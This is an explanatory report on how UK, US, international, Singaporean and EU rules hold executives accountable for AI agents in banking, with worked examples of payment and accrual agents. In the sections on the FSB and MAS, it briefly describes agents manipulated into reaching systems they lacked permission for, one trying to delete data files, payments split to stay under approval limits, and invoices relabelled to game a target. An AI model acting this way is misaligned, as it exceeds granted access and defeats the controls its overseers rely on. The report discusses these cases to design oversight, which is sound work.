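The publication establishes some of a senior manager's duties. The FCA considers it good practice for managers to be accountable for AI in their own areas and to take responsibility for its risks from the design stage. They don't have to be technical experts, but they must understand the AI well enough to oversee it and challenge the people who run it. The firm should be able to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it.

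The head of lending therefore needs to know that a language model can misread a payslip, that the supplier can change the model, and how the bank would find out, but she doesn't need to know how the model reads a payslip. If something goes wrong, saying that the technology department chose the supplier would be a poor defence. This answers the Treasury Committee's question about understanding, though only in general terms, and it came before the committee's deadline.

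It is still unclear how much checking is enough. The FCA deliberately avoided a single model for every firm, so the head of lending must decide whether to compare 50 payslips or 5,000 after an update, whether to suspend the agent while her staff do it, and what to do if the supplier won't share its test results. The FCA calls the examples illustrative, so a manager who follows all of them could still have missed a step that was reasonable for her system.

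Because the examples change regularly, a check that looks thorough in 2026 may look inadequate two years later. The head of lending should keep a dated record of the guidance, test results and objections she considered, so that the regulator can judge her decision by what she knew when she made it.

### Who answers for AI in practice

A week after the examples, the regulators published their fourth survey of AI in the industry, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 firms, 86% said they used AI. The figure in 2024 was 75%, but the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes.

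Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 84 (80%) had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only about two firms (2%) reported agents with broad autonomy. The survey was voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), so firms keen on AI may have been more likely to take part.

Firms also remain cautious about what agents may do. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Mills's fifth level is therefore still rare in these firms. This gives the regulators some time, though perhaps not much if firms expand what agents may do as quickly as they adopted agents.

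Most firms reported formal accountability structures, and usually made business leaders and executive management responsible for AI systems and their outputs. About 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI. Firms reported human approval and checks before deployment much more often than continuing monitoring or periodic review once a system was in use. Checks before deployment would not catch the bank's payslip error, because the agent was working properly when the bank approved it.

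Firms also tended to know less about the AI they were responsible for when it came from a supplier. The figures for relying on deep technical understanding were 77% for systems built in-house and 24% for suppliers' systems. These could be percentages of systems or of firms, though Lewis Silkin's wording suggests firms. For the most important suppliers' systems, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. Some of these firms may also have run their own tests. A week earlier, the FCA had criticised relying on suppliers' assurances without testing their systems.

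### The arguments for flexible rules and firmer guidance

The regulators' main argument for flexibility is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), said that AI evolves faster than traditional regulation. Mills counted more than 20 leading models released during his review, which began in late 2025. One familiar way for banks to validate a model is to understand how it turns inputs into outputs. At three roundtables with regulated firms in late 2025, several participants said this was no longer sustainable for generative AI and agents. A rule written around that approach would have obliged managers to keep using it for these systems.

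The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules or guidance specific to AI. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* likewise found strong support for rules that apply to all technologies. Regulated firms often prefer lighter rules, so their support is weak evidence that the current ones protect customers. Some firms still wanted the regulators to share examples of good and bad practice. Among members of the industry group TheCityUK, some favoured non-binding scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

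One argument for firmer guidance is that a vague standard is unfair to executives, who may learn what it required only when a regulator investigates them. Vague standards can also slow useful projects. Participants at the roundtables said cautious risk departments might be delaying AI, partly because they wanted to show full compliance with supervisors' expectations. Clear minimum checks could let those departments approve projects sooner.

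Court or tribunal decisions could eventually clarify the standard, but there is little sign of them so far. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a recruitment company's guide that predates the October publication, mentions no enforcement case that sets a precedent for overseeing AI. Executives still have to reason from cases about conventional technology, such as Abarca's.

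The regulators' argument is stronger against rules about the technology than against minimum checks. Requirements to retest a fixed set of payslips whenever a supplier changes its model, and to name the person who can suspend the agent, would suit today's models and probably those of 2030. Some members of the AI Consortium, which advises the Bank and the FCA, thought firms might need predefined circuit breakers for certain high-risk uses (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They also noted that suppliers often change their models at short notice, which is a good reason to require the retest.

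Even minimum checks have drawbacks. A small broker that uses AI to summarise emails shouldn't have to run the same tests as a bank that uses it to approve loans, so any requirement would need to depend on the risk. A list of required tests could also become a formality, as the department heads' near-identical statements did at TSB. Still, one mandatory test after each update would have exposed the bonus error within days, while a general duty to monitor the agent might not have.

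### A framework for agents that act for customers

So far the bank has controlled its own agent. Accountability becomes harder to trace when a customer brings an agent made by another company and tells it to move her money. The FCA plans to develop a framework for this with the industry, other regulators and AI companies. It will cover agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability, and how agents carry out transactions.

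According to Mills, existing arrangements are inadequate because payment rules assume that a person approves each payment, whereas an agent may act for months on a permission given once. He suggests limiting these permissions and letting customers withdraw them. For example, a customer might let an agent move up to £500 a month into savings and cancel that permission at any time. Before making a transfer, the bank would have to confirm whose agent requested it and whether the permission covered it. The bank would also need a record that an investigator could follow later.

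Suppose the agent moves £500 the day before the customer's rent is due, and the rent payment fails. The agent stayed within its limit and the bank followed a valid instruction, so naming a senior manager at the bank may not help the customer. Someone first has to decide whether the bank, the agent's developer or the customer bears the loss. In a joint statement on 30 October 2026, the FCA and three other regulators said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. This gives a clear answer when a bank deploys the agent, but a less complete one when several organisations each provide part of the service. The FCA has not yet explained how its framework would divide responsibility between them. Mondaq suggests the FCA might endorse an agreed industry standard.

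### Reporting failures and near-misses

The FCA also confirmed in October that firms' existing duty to report major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said near-miss reporting for agentic AI "is becoming a national security priority" as well as a regulatory one. These reports could provide evidence that is now mostly missing, because a firm that catches an agent's mistake in time rarely has a reason to disclose it.

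A useful definition of a near-miss might cover errors that would have caused serious harm and that no designed control would have stopped. If an AI agent tries to approve a £50,000 loan and a hard limit blocks it, the control has worked as intended, and a bank that reported every such event could overwhelm the regulator with routine messages. But if the agent approves the loan and a clerk happens to notice because she recognises the applicant, only luck prevented the loss. A sudden rise in blocked loans could also be worth reporting, since it may mean that the agent has changed.

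Personal accountability could discourage honest reports. A head of lending who reports a near-miss gives the regulator evidence about weaknesses in her own controls. If she expects an investigation, she may describe the event as a minor error. The FCA could reduce this problem by treating a prompt report and a proper repair as evidence that the manager took reasonable steps, while still acting against managers who ignored repeated warnings.

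Reports from many firms could also reveal problems that no single manager can see. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that autonomous AI could amplify market volatility and strains on the supply of cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee was concerned about agents at different firms responding to similar information or interacting with one another. If ten banks' agents used the same model to manage spare cash, they might all withdraw it from the same fund on the same morning. Each bank's executive could show that her agent had stayed within its limits, but only a regulator with information from all ten banks could anticipate the withdrawals.

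## United States: executives who certify the controls over financial reporting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the main US law on financial reporting, requires two executives to sign for the whole company, whereas British regulators give each senior manager an area of business to answer for. Congress passed the act after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. It applies to companies that file reports with the SEC, which include most large listed banks and insurers.

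### What the two executives sign

| Section of the Act | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Certify each quarterly and annual report, and their own work on the controls |
| 404(a) | Management | Assesses the controls over financial reporting once a year |
| 404(b) | The outside auditor, at many larger companies | Gives its own opinion on those controls |
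| 906 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Certify, under criminal law, that the report meets legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances |

Controls over financial reporting are the procedures, such as approvals and reconciliations, that make the accounts reliable. They also cover unauthorised uses of the company's assets that could materially affect the accounts.

Under section 302, each executive certifies that, to their knowledge, the report isn't misleading and the accounts are fair. They also certify that they are responsible for the controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. Because these last statements concern the executives' own conduct, a chief financial officer who signs without evaluating the controls has made a false statement, even if every figure in the accounts is right.

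### Civil and criminal exposure

The SEC can bring a civil case against an executive who signs a false section 302 certificate or fails to sign one, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016). An honest executive isn't automatically liable for a wrong figure, because the signer certifies the accounts based on what they know. To establish fraud, the SEC generally has to prove intent or recklessness, but negligence is enough for some other civil charges.

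Section 906 applies only to executives who certify a report with actual knowledge that it doesn't meet the requirements. They face up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to twenty years and $5 million if the false certification is also wilful. Failing to ask how an AI agent works wouldn't normally be enough for a conviction, although a jury might infer knowledge if the executive had deliberately avoided finding out.

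Executives can also lose pay over misconduct they knew nothing about. If misconduct forces a company to correct its published accounts, section 304 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to repay bonuses they received in the year after the wrong accounts came out. The court in *Jensen* held that this applies even when someone else committed the misconduct.

### An AI agent that posts a month-end entry

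Suppose a listed American bank lets an AI agent handle accruals, the entries for costs the bank has incurred but not yet been billed for. A contractor runs the bank's call centre for $3 million a month. At the end of October the agent reads the contract and past invoices, proposes an expense of $3 million with a matching liability, and posts both to the accounts.

An agent that both prepares and approves an entry breaks the maker-checker rule. Most US companies organise their controls around a framework from COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance bodies. COSO commissioned a guide to applying that framework to generative AI, the technology behind most AI agents. The guide, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve its output. In one of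 its examples, an agent posts an entry automatically only if the agent's confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy, and all other entries go to a person.

A confidence threshold is a weak control by itself because, as the guide warns, generative AI can be confidently wrong. The bank could also bar the agent from posting entries above $100,000 alone, which would send the $3 million accrual to an accountant. It also needs to watch for what Emett and colleagues call threshold creep. Staff with a long queue at month-end might lower the required confidence from 95% to 90%, then to 85%, until the agent posts almost everything. The guide therefore requires several people to approve any threshold change and someone to check a sample of entries afterwards.

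Changes to the agent itself are harder to control. Auditors have traditionally been able to test an automated control once and rely on the result in later years if the program hasn't changed. This doesn't work well for an AI agent, because its supplier may change the model and its answers can vary even when nothing has changed. Emett and colleagues want companies to reassess the risk before a significant change takes effect, including one made by a supplier. If the supplier allows it, the bank could refuse new releases from a week before the end of each quarter until it has finished the accounts. Otherwise its staff may have to test a new model during their busiest week.

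The evidence of review that the bank needs depends on whether it relies on the agent. Under COSO's working definition, a company relies on AI when it uses the AI's output as part of its evidence that a control works. If the accountant approves the $3 million after looking only at the agent's output, the bank is relying on the agent and needs records of the prompt, settings, model version and how staff resolved exceptions. If she recalculates the figure from the contract, the bank needs less evidence about the AI.

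Emett and colleagues also treat it as non-reliance when a person redoes only a sample of the agent's work. That seems generous. Suppose the agent prepares 2,000 accruals and gets 1% of them wrong, and the accountant checks 60 at random. The chance that she finds no error is:

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%

She would probably find no errors in her sample, even though about 20 entries were wrong, and she would still be relying on the agent for the other 1,940. Checking all the largest entries and sampling the rest would be better, because a few large errors could matter more than many small ones.

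### The sign-offs beneath the executives

Neither executive can inspect 2,000 accruals. In many companies, managers below them sign internal certificates each quarter, though the Act doesn't require these. At the bank, the accountant might sign for the entries she reviewed, the head of technology for changes to the systems, and the controller, who runs the accounting department, for the accounts as a whole. All three could sign honestly even if nobody had checked how the agent decides that the bank owes money.

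Emett and colleagues recommend a named owner for each AI tool, with the authority to change it and accountability for the results. The agent's owner could also sign a quarterly statement, but it should contain facts that the controller can check:

- how many entries the agent posted without review, and their total value;
- which model releases it used, and who approved each one;
- every change to its permissions, instructions or thresholds;
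- which entries staff later reversed, and why.

A general statement that the controls "operated effectively" would be much less useful. When Knight Capital's chief executive certified its trading controls, he had similar certificates from eight senior employees, but those certificates were based on reviews that had missed the faulty router.

### When a fault becomes a material weakness

In November the call-centre contractor switches from monthly to quarterly billing, with the first quarterly bill due at the end of January. The agent finds no invoice for November or December, treats the bank as owing nothing, and posts no accrual. By 31 December the bank's recorded costs are $6 million too low, so its profit before tax is $6 million too high.

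Emett and colleagues describe a similar error by an AI system that estimated accruals from past invoices. Staff found the missing cost when they compared the month's spending with what they expected. The error still delayed the accounts and contributed to an adjustment the next month. The company then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had the controller review the system's accrual logic every month.

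Under SEC rules, a material weakness is a flaw in the controls, or a combination of flaws, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. The test covers errors that could happen as well as those that did. Suppose the bank earns $200 million a year before tax and treats 5% of that, or $10 million, as material. The $6 million error is below that threshold. But the agent uses the same logic for every supplier, and two errors of that size would total $12 million. The bank has to judge whether a misstatement that large is reasonably possible.

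It also has to consider whether another control would catch the problem. Perhaps a manager investigates any supplier whose monthly cost differs from the budget by more than $2 million. She would notice a missing $3 million. But if eight smaller contractors, each costing $1 million a month, made the same switch, the accounts could omit $16 million over two months without triggering her check. The check would also be much weaker if the agent wrote the explanations for unusual costs and the manager simply accepted them.

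If no other control is good enough, the bank has a material weakness. Management can't conclude that the controls are effective and must disclose the weakness. A less serious flaw may still be a significant deficiency, which the executives must report to the auditor and the audit committee. The annual assessment covers the controls as they stand on the last day of the financial year, so the bank can report effective controls if it fixes the agent early enough to show that the repair works.

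Emett and colleagues suggest that companies may eventually judge AI controls by whether measures such as accuracy, bias and data leaks stay within acceptable ranges, instead of by pass or fail. That would suit a system that is never perfectly consistent. But an agent could be 99% accurate and still omit the bank's largest accrual, so at least one of the limits should be in dollars.

### Guidance from the SEC, the audit regulator and the profession

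The SEC has left companies to apply general principles to AI. In June 2025, Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025) reported that Anita Doutt, then an acting deputy chief accountant, had named risk assessments and the ability to retrace an AI tool's steps as key safeguards. A year later another deputy chief accountant, Michal Dusza, said the technology was changing too quickly for prescriptive rules, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders Not Prescriptive Rules for Financial Reporting* (2026). For now, SEC staff refer companies to frameworks such as COSO's and to the agency's existing guidance for management. The COSO guide isn't law, so following it doesn't prove that a company's controls work.

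The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, was still consulting on its priorities in spring 2026. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reported that George Botic, a board member, had asked for views on updating audit standards as companies and auditors use more AI. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) reported that in June the PCAOB's staff set up a process for audit firms to consult them on applying the current standards. An auditor unsure how to test the accrual agent could use this process.

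In October the American Institute of CPAs advised auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). This includes AI outside the accounting department that affects the accounts indirectly.

Financial Executives International, a body for senior finance staff, published a framework in June that concentrates on checking an AI system's results instead of its inner workings. FEI (2026) proposes four approaches, which companies can combine. They would differ in how well they caught the missing accrual:

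| Approach | Would it catch the missing $6 million? |
|---|---|
| A person reviews the output at important points | Only if the reviewer looks for entries that should exist, since there is no entry to approve |
| Staff test the system on cases with known answers | Yes, if someone has included a supplier that changes its billing |
| A second, independent model does the same work | Perhaps not, if it also looks only at invoices |
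| Software monitors the results for unusual patterns | Probably, because a regular monthly cost has disappeared |

Corporate controllers and chief accounting officers wrote the framework. They know the work well, but they benefit from tests their own departments can easily pass.

### How bank regulators treat generative and agentic AI

Banks have separate guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from a wrong or misused model. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced guidance from 2011, which the FDIC adopted in 2017. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the change.

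Older summaries can therefore mislead. *Agentic AI* (2025), advice to small banks from the law firm Phelps Dunbar, recommended treating an agent as a composite model under the 2011 guidance. This was reasonable in October 2025, but regulators have since withdrawn the guidance.

The guidance can now cover only part of an accounting workflow. It may cover a conventional statistical model that the bank uses to forecast the size of each accrual, but it excludes the agent that decides whether to post the entry. It also excludes simple fixed rules, such as one that blocks entries above $100,000. A reviewer who tests only what the guidance covers could approve the forecast without examining the agent.

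The guidance also has less force than many summaries imply. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion of assets, and won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* explains that they can still criticise weak risk management that leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Agents also need controls even though the guidance excludes them. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026) quotes a footnote telling banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for tools outside the guidance. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made a similar point in May, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

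CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were already asking banks about those controls, including kill switches and human oversight. By October, they were asking who approves agents' actions and whether banks can trace agents' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

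On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers of risk, from Tier 4, where people control the AI and it exposes no customer or financial data, to Tier 1, where it has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. Under this approach, the accrual agent would be riskier if the bank let it post entries instead of only proposing them, even if the model stayed the same.

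The OCC also tells examiners to look for substantive human oversight. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), reviewers may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or stop an action. Capacity could be a problem at month-end. Two accountants splitting 2,000 accruals over two eight-hour days would have less than a minute to review each one.

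Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that under the framework, it may also be insufficient to validate a system only once if prompts, updates or suppliers can change its behaviour. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions. These records would also help the bank's chief financial officer decide whether to sign the certification of controls over financial reporting.

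In April the three agencies also promised a joint request for information on banks' use of AI. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reported on a separate FDIC consultation on technology examinations, which mentions agentic AI.

### Whether certification improved reporting

Most of the evidence on certification comes from the years just after 2002 and does not cover AI. In June 2002, a month before the Act became law, the SEC ordered the top executives of more than 900 large companies to swear to their latest accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found little sign that investors cared. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Companies* (Hirtle, 2006) found that bank shares tended to rise when executives certified. Banks' accounts are hard for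 outsiders to judge, so certification may have reassured their investors more. However, share prices reflect what investors believed and do not show whether the accounts became more accurate.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied company accounts in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. They found that after the Act, companies relied less on accounting estimates such as accruals to make their profits look better, and more on business decisions such as cutting research spending. Researchers can't credit the executives' signatures alone for the improvement in accounting, because the Act also created the PCAOB and strengthened audit committees, and the scandals had made people more careful.

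The evidence on section 404 is stronger because companies at first had to comply only above a certain size, so those just above it can be compared with those just below. Iliev (2010) made this comparison among small companies in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* and found that compliance made reported profits more cautious, but was expensive and on balance reduced the companies' market value. These results concern the assessment of controls, not the executives' certificates, and may not apply to a large bank.

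Executives have been sanctioned for false certification, usually in cases that included other charges. After a fraud of about $2.7 billion at the healthcare company HealthSouth, a former chief financial officer, Weston Smith, pleaded guilty in 2003 to charges that included false certification. A jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had admitted their part in the fraud. His acquittal suggests how hard it can be to prove what a chief executive knew. Gibson Dunn reports that the SEC created an enforcement unit for accounting cases in August 2026. The unit may bring more cases, but case counts won't include executives who delayed a report because they didn't want to sign it.

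### A signature compared with an area of business

American certification covers errors that cross departments better than the British regime does. The missing accrual involves the contractor's manager, the technology department and the accountants, and a British bank would first have to establish whose area it belonged to. In the United States, the chief executive and chief financial officer certify the controls over financial reporting for the whole company. But they have little direct contact with the agent, so the reliability of their certificates depends on the information they receive.

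The British duty covers much more of what an agent might do than the American one does. In the example of the misread payslips, the bank lent an extra £90,000 a month, which is far too small to matter to a large bank's accounts. Two American executives could therefore truthfully certify those accounts, but the British head of lending would still have to explain what she had done to control the agent.

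The two systems also treat carelessness differently. The PRA fined TSB's Carlos Abarca for failing to take reasonable steps, without finding that he had been dishonest or reckless. That finding would not support a criminal charge under section 906, which requires knowledge. But investigators can compare the exact wording of an American certificate with what the executive knew on the date of signing. A British manager's duty is not tied to a signing date, so it applies on the day someone raises the agent's posting limit, which could be months before the next American certificate.

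## International, Singaporean and European Union rules on when an AI agent needs human approval

The Financial Stability Board's 12 sound practices for AI cover when an AI agent should stop and ask a person, which British and American accountability rules mostly leave to each firm. The Board published a draft on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Singapore's financial regulator has proposed similar guidelines, and the European Union has passed a law on human oversight of AI. Only the EU's rules are binding, but they do not yet apply to banks' and insurers' high-risk systems.

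### The twelve sound practices

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists four practices for the whole organisation: strategic direction, governance and accountability, risk management, and the ability to adapt as the technology changes. The other eight apply to each use of AI: assessing its risks, choosing the technology, managing data, explaining results, testing performance, arranging human oversight, protecting against cyber attacks, and managing suppliers.

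The twelve practices are voluntary, and the Board calls them a menu. A small insurer that uses AI to summarise letters may need only a few. A firm that adopts all twelve must still obey the law wherever it operates.

The Financial Stability Board's draft practices could still affect how regulators treat firms. The Board strongly encouraged directors and senior managers to consult them, and the law firm Skadden expected them to influence supervision (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). An examiner judging whether a bank's controls are adequate needs something to compare them with, and an international list is convenient.

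The final report also includes some evidence that agents need restrictions. While testing its agents before deployment, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, DIGIT reported. One agent tried to delete data files. Because the insurer found these problems through testing, the case supports testing as much as human approval.

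### Sound Practice 10 and its forms of oversight

Under Sound Practice 10, firms should match human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the final text, lists the same five features, so this part of the draft was kept.

The June draft described six common forms of oversight, which a firm can combine.

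| Form | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | Supervise with the help of other AI | Responding to automated alerts about a system's performance |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer becomes frustrated |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its guardrails | Overseeing a highly autonomous agent |
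| Kill switch | Stop the AI or reduce what it can do | Disabling a trading algorithm |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the AI's decisions | Reconsidering a loan refusal |

These forms work at different times. Someone in command sets the agent's limits before it starts, an approver acts before a particular payment leaves, and a person hearing an appeal acts after the decision has affected a customer. An appeal can correct a refused loan, at least if the customer still needs the money. Appeals are much less useful when the agent has paid a fraudster, because the fraudster will not appeal.

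The draft's kill switch can also work in stages. A bank might first stop an agent from making payments but let it keep preparing them for staff, then disconnect it completely if the problem continues. When TSB's new platform failed in 2018, the bank had no working system to return to. A staged switch is meant to avoid this by handing work back to people, which requires enough trained staff to do it.

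The Board wanted meaningful oversight, which it defined as giving people enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggested measuring reviewers on the quality of their decisions, and recording when and why they overrule the AI. It also proposed that staff who monitor a system after release should not have helped build it, and that firms should document who is responsible at each stage. The draft did not require a single senior executive to answer for the whole system, whereas the British regime usually would.

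### Controls on agents that move money

For agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money, the draft listed three controls:

- a person's approval, or approval by two people, for transactions above a certain value;
- no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment;
- an audit trail of the agent's transactions.

The second control is the strictest, because an agent with no connection to the payment system cannot pay anyone by mistake. But a person must then handle every payment, from a £20 refund to a £2 million transfer, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent. A firm could start this way and later let the agent make small payments alone, keeping human approval for larger ones. This order is consistent with the draft, which recommended limiting an agent's access to other systems until the firm was confident that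 the agent could use them safely.

The Board did not suggest a value above which a second person should approve a transaction, and a single figure would make little sense for firms of different sizes. How well approval by two people works also depends on what each person checks. At Citigroup, three approvers shared the same misunderstanding of the bank's payment software.

The draft therefore recommended looking for rubber-stamping, where reviewers consistently approve an agent's proposals without changing them. Suppose a reviewer has approved all 400 of an agent's latest requests. If the agent makes a mistake in 1% of its requests, the chance that all 400 were correct is:

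0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%

She has almost certainly approved at least one mistake, unless the agent is very rarely wrong. If it is wrong only once in 1,000 requests, the chance that all 400 were correct is about 67%. An approval rate of 100% therefore doesn't prove carelessness, but it is a reason to investigate, which the firm can do by having someone else recheck a sample of the 400. The Board also wanted firms to investigate when reviewers overrule an agent so often that its aims seem not to match the firm's.

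An agent can also make a correct payment in an unacceptable way, such as by searching thousands of customers' records for one account number. The draft recommended recording the agent's important intermediate steps and watching for agents that query more databases than a task requires. An approver who sees only the finished payment cannot see these steps, so somebody else has to review the records of them.

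### From the June draft to the October text

The Board strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation. CNA reported that, in the final text, the Board calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

The idea was already in the June draft as one item in a long list, and by October the Board had made it a main recommendation. The draft suggested that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original task. It also suggested triggers for changing the form of oversight, for example from occasional checks to approval of every decision when performance gets worse.

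A trigger works best when it depends on facts the agent cannot alter. The amount of a payment, whether the firm has paid the recipient before, and whether the payment can be reversed are suitable if separate software looks them up. The draft also gave a low confidence score as a reason for a person to step in, but that should not be the only trigger, because COSO warns that generative AI can be confidently wrong.

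The Board's other main change was to remove the comparison of agents to "synthetic employees", under which firms would have adapted their staff controls and procedures to agents as their use of agents grew. The Board now stresses that agents do not reason like humans.

An employee told to clear all overdue invoices by Friday would understand that the firm should pay the valid ones and query the rest. An agent might mark every invoice as disputed, which also leaves none overdue. A manager who thinks of the agent as a new colleague may not foresee this, and so may not require approval for changing an invoice's status. The draft's advice to give agents separate identities and limited permissions, as Zafin does, doesn't depend on comparing agents to employees.

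Press reports on the final text focused on these two changes, so a firm that wants to rely on the draft's three payment controls should first check their wording in the October version.

### Singapore's guidelines on AI risk

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* in November 2025. The consultation ran until 31 January 2026, and MAS proposed to give firms twelve months to adjust after it issued a final version. The details here come from the proposal, so firms should check them against any final text.

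MAS intends the guidelines for all the financial institutions it regulates, and they cover generative AI and AI agents. A firm would have to find out where it uses AI, keep an inventory, and assess how material each use is. The assessment has three parts:

- impact, meaning how much harm the AI could do to the firm, its customers or others;
- complexity, meaning how hard the AI is to understand and predict;
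- reliance, meaning how far the firm depends on the AI, including how much it lets the AI do alone.

A firm would then apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to the result. Suppose a bank uses an agent to draft replies to customers' complaints, and an employee reads each draft before sending it. If the bank lets the agent send replies and pay compensation itself, the bank relies on the model more and the possible harm rises, even though the model is no more complex. The bank should then reassess the agent and decide which payments need approval. Neither MAS nor the Financial Stability Board proposed an amount above which a payment would need it.

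Boards and senior managers would be responsible for overseeing AI risk. A Singaporean bank could use MAS's existing guidelines on individual accountability to decide which of them answers for the complaints agent.

The Singaporean and international texts are alike partly because the same people worked on them. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, led the Board's work on AI, according to its June press release (FSB, 2026). The texts' agreement is therefore weak evidence that regulators in different countries reached the same view independently.

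### One payment, from authorisation to escalation

MAS addresses run time, the period when an agent is working, in a separate framework for safeguarding agentic finance. Unlike an inventory or a risk assessment, run-time safeguards have to act within seconds, before an action takes effect.

The example below uses an invented bank and invented amounts, and takes most of its controls from the Financial Stability Board's June draft, not from MAS. A Singaporean bank offers small businesses an agent that pays their bills. A restaurant owner tells it to pay S$60,000 for new ovens and forwards the supplier's invoice.

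**Authorisation.** The agent cannot reach the payment system, so it submits a proposal with the recipient, account number, amount and invoice. Ordinary software checks that the request comes from the restaurant's agent and that the owner has allowed it to pay suppliers. The bank requires two employees to approve any payment above S$50,000, so the software sends the proposal to both. One compares it with the invoice. The other phones the owner on the number the bank already holds and asks how much he expects to pay and to whom. Because they use different evidence, the second employee may catch a forged invoice that the first accepts.

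**Recording.** The software saves the owner's instruction, the invoice, the agent's identity, the rule that required approval, and what each employee saw and decided. It also records every system the agent consulted. If the agent had searched other restaurants' accounts for the supplier's details, the bank would need to know, even if the details were correct. The agent should not be able to edit these records.

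The owner tells the second employee that he agreed to pay S$60,000, but to a different account. She refers the payment to the bank's fraud team, and the software holds it. If nobody on the team responds within an hour, the software contacts a named deputy. It never treats silence as approval, because a fraudulent payment could then go through when the team was too busy to respond.

The agent may try to complete its task another way, such as by proposing two payments of S$30,000 to the same account, each below the limit. It could do this without intending to deceive, since splitting a bill is an ordinary way to deal with a payment limit. The software should therefore add up all payments to one recipient over, say, a week, and refuse any new proposal to pay an account that the fraud team is investigating.

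### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on both the organisation that develops a high-risk AI system (the "provider") and the one that uses it (the "deployer").

Article 14 is about design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its context. The people who oversee it must be able to:

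- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Suppose a bank's system recommends refusing a woman's application for a €10,000 loan. The loan officer needs to see enough of the system's reasons to notice that it counted her student grant as a debt, and needs a way to approve the loan anyway. If the bank presses the stop button, it is probably safer to send waiting applications to staff than to refuse them all, which would harm the applicants.

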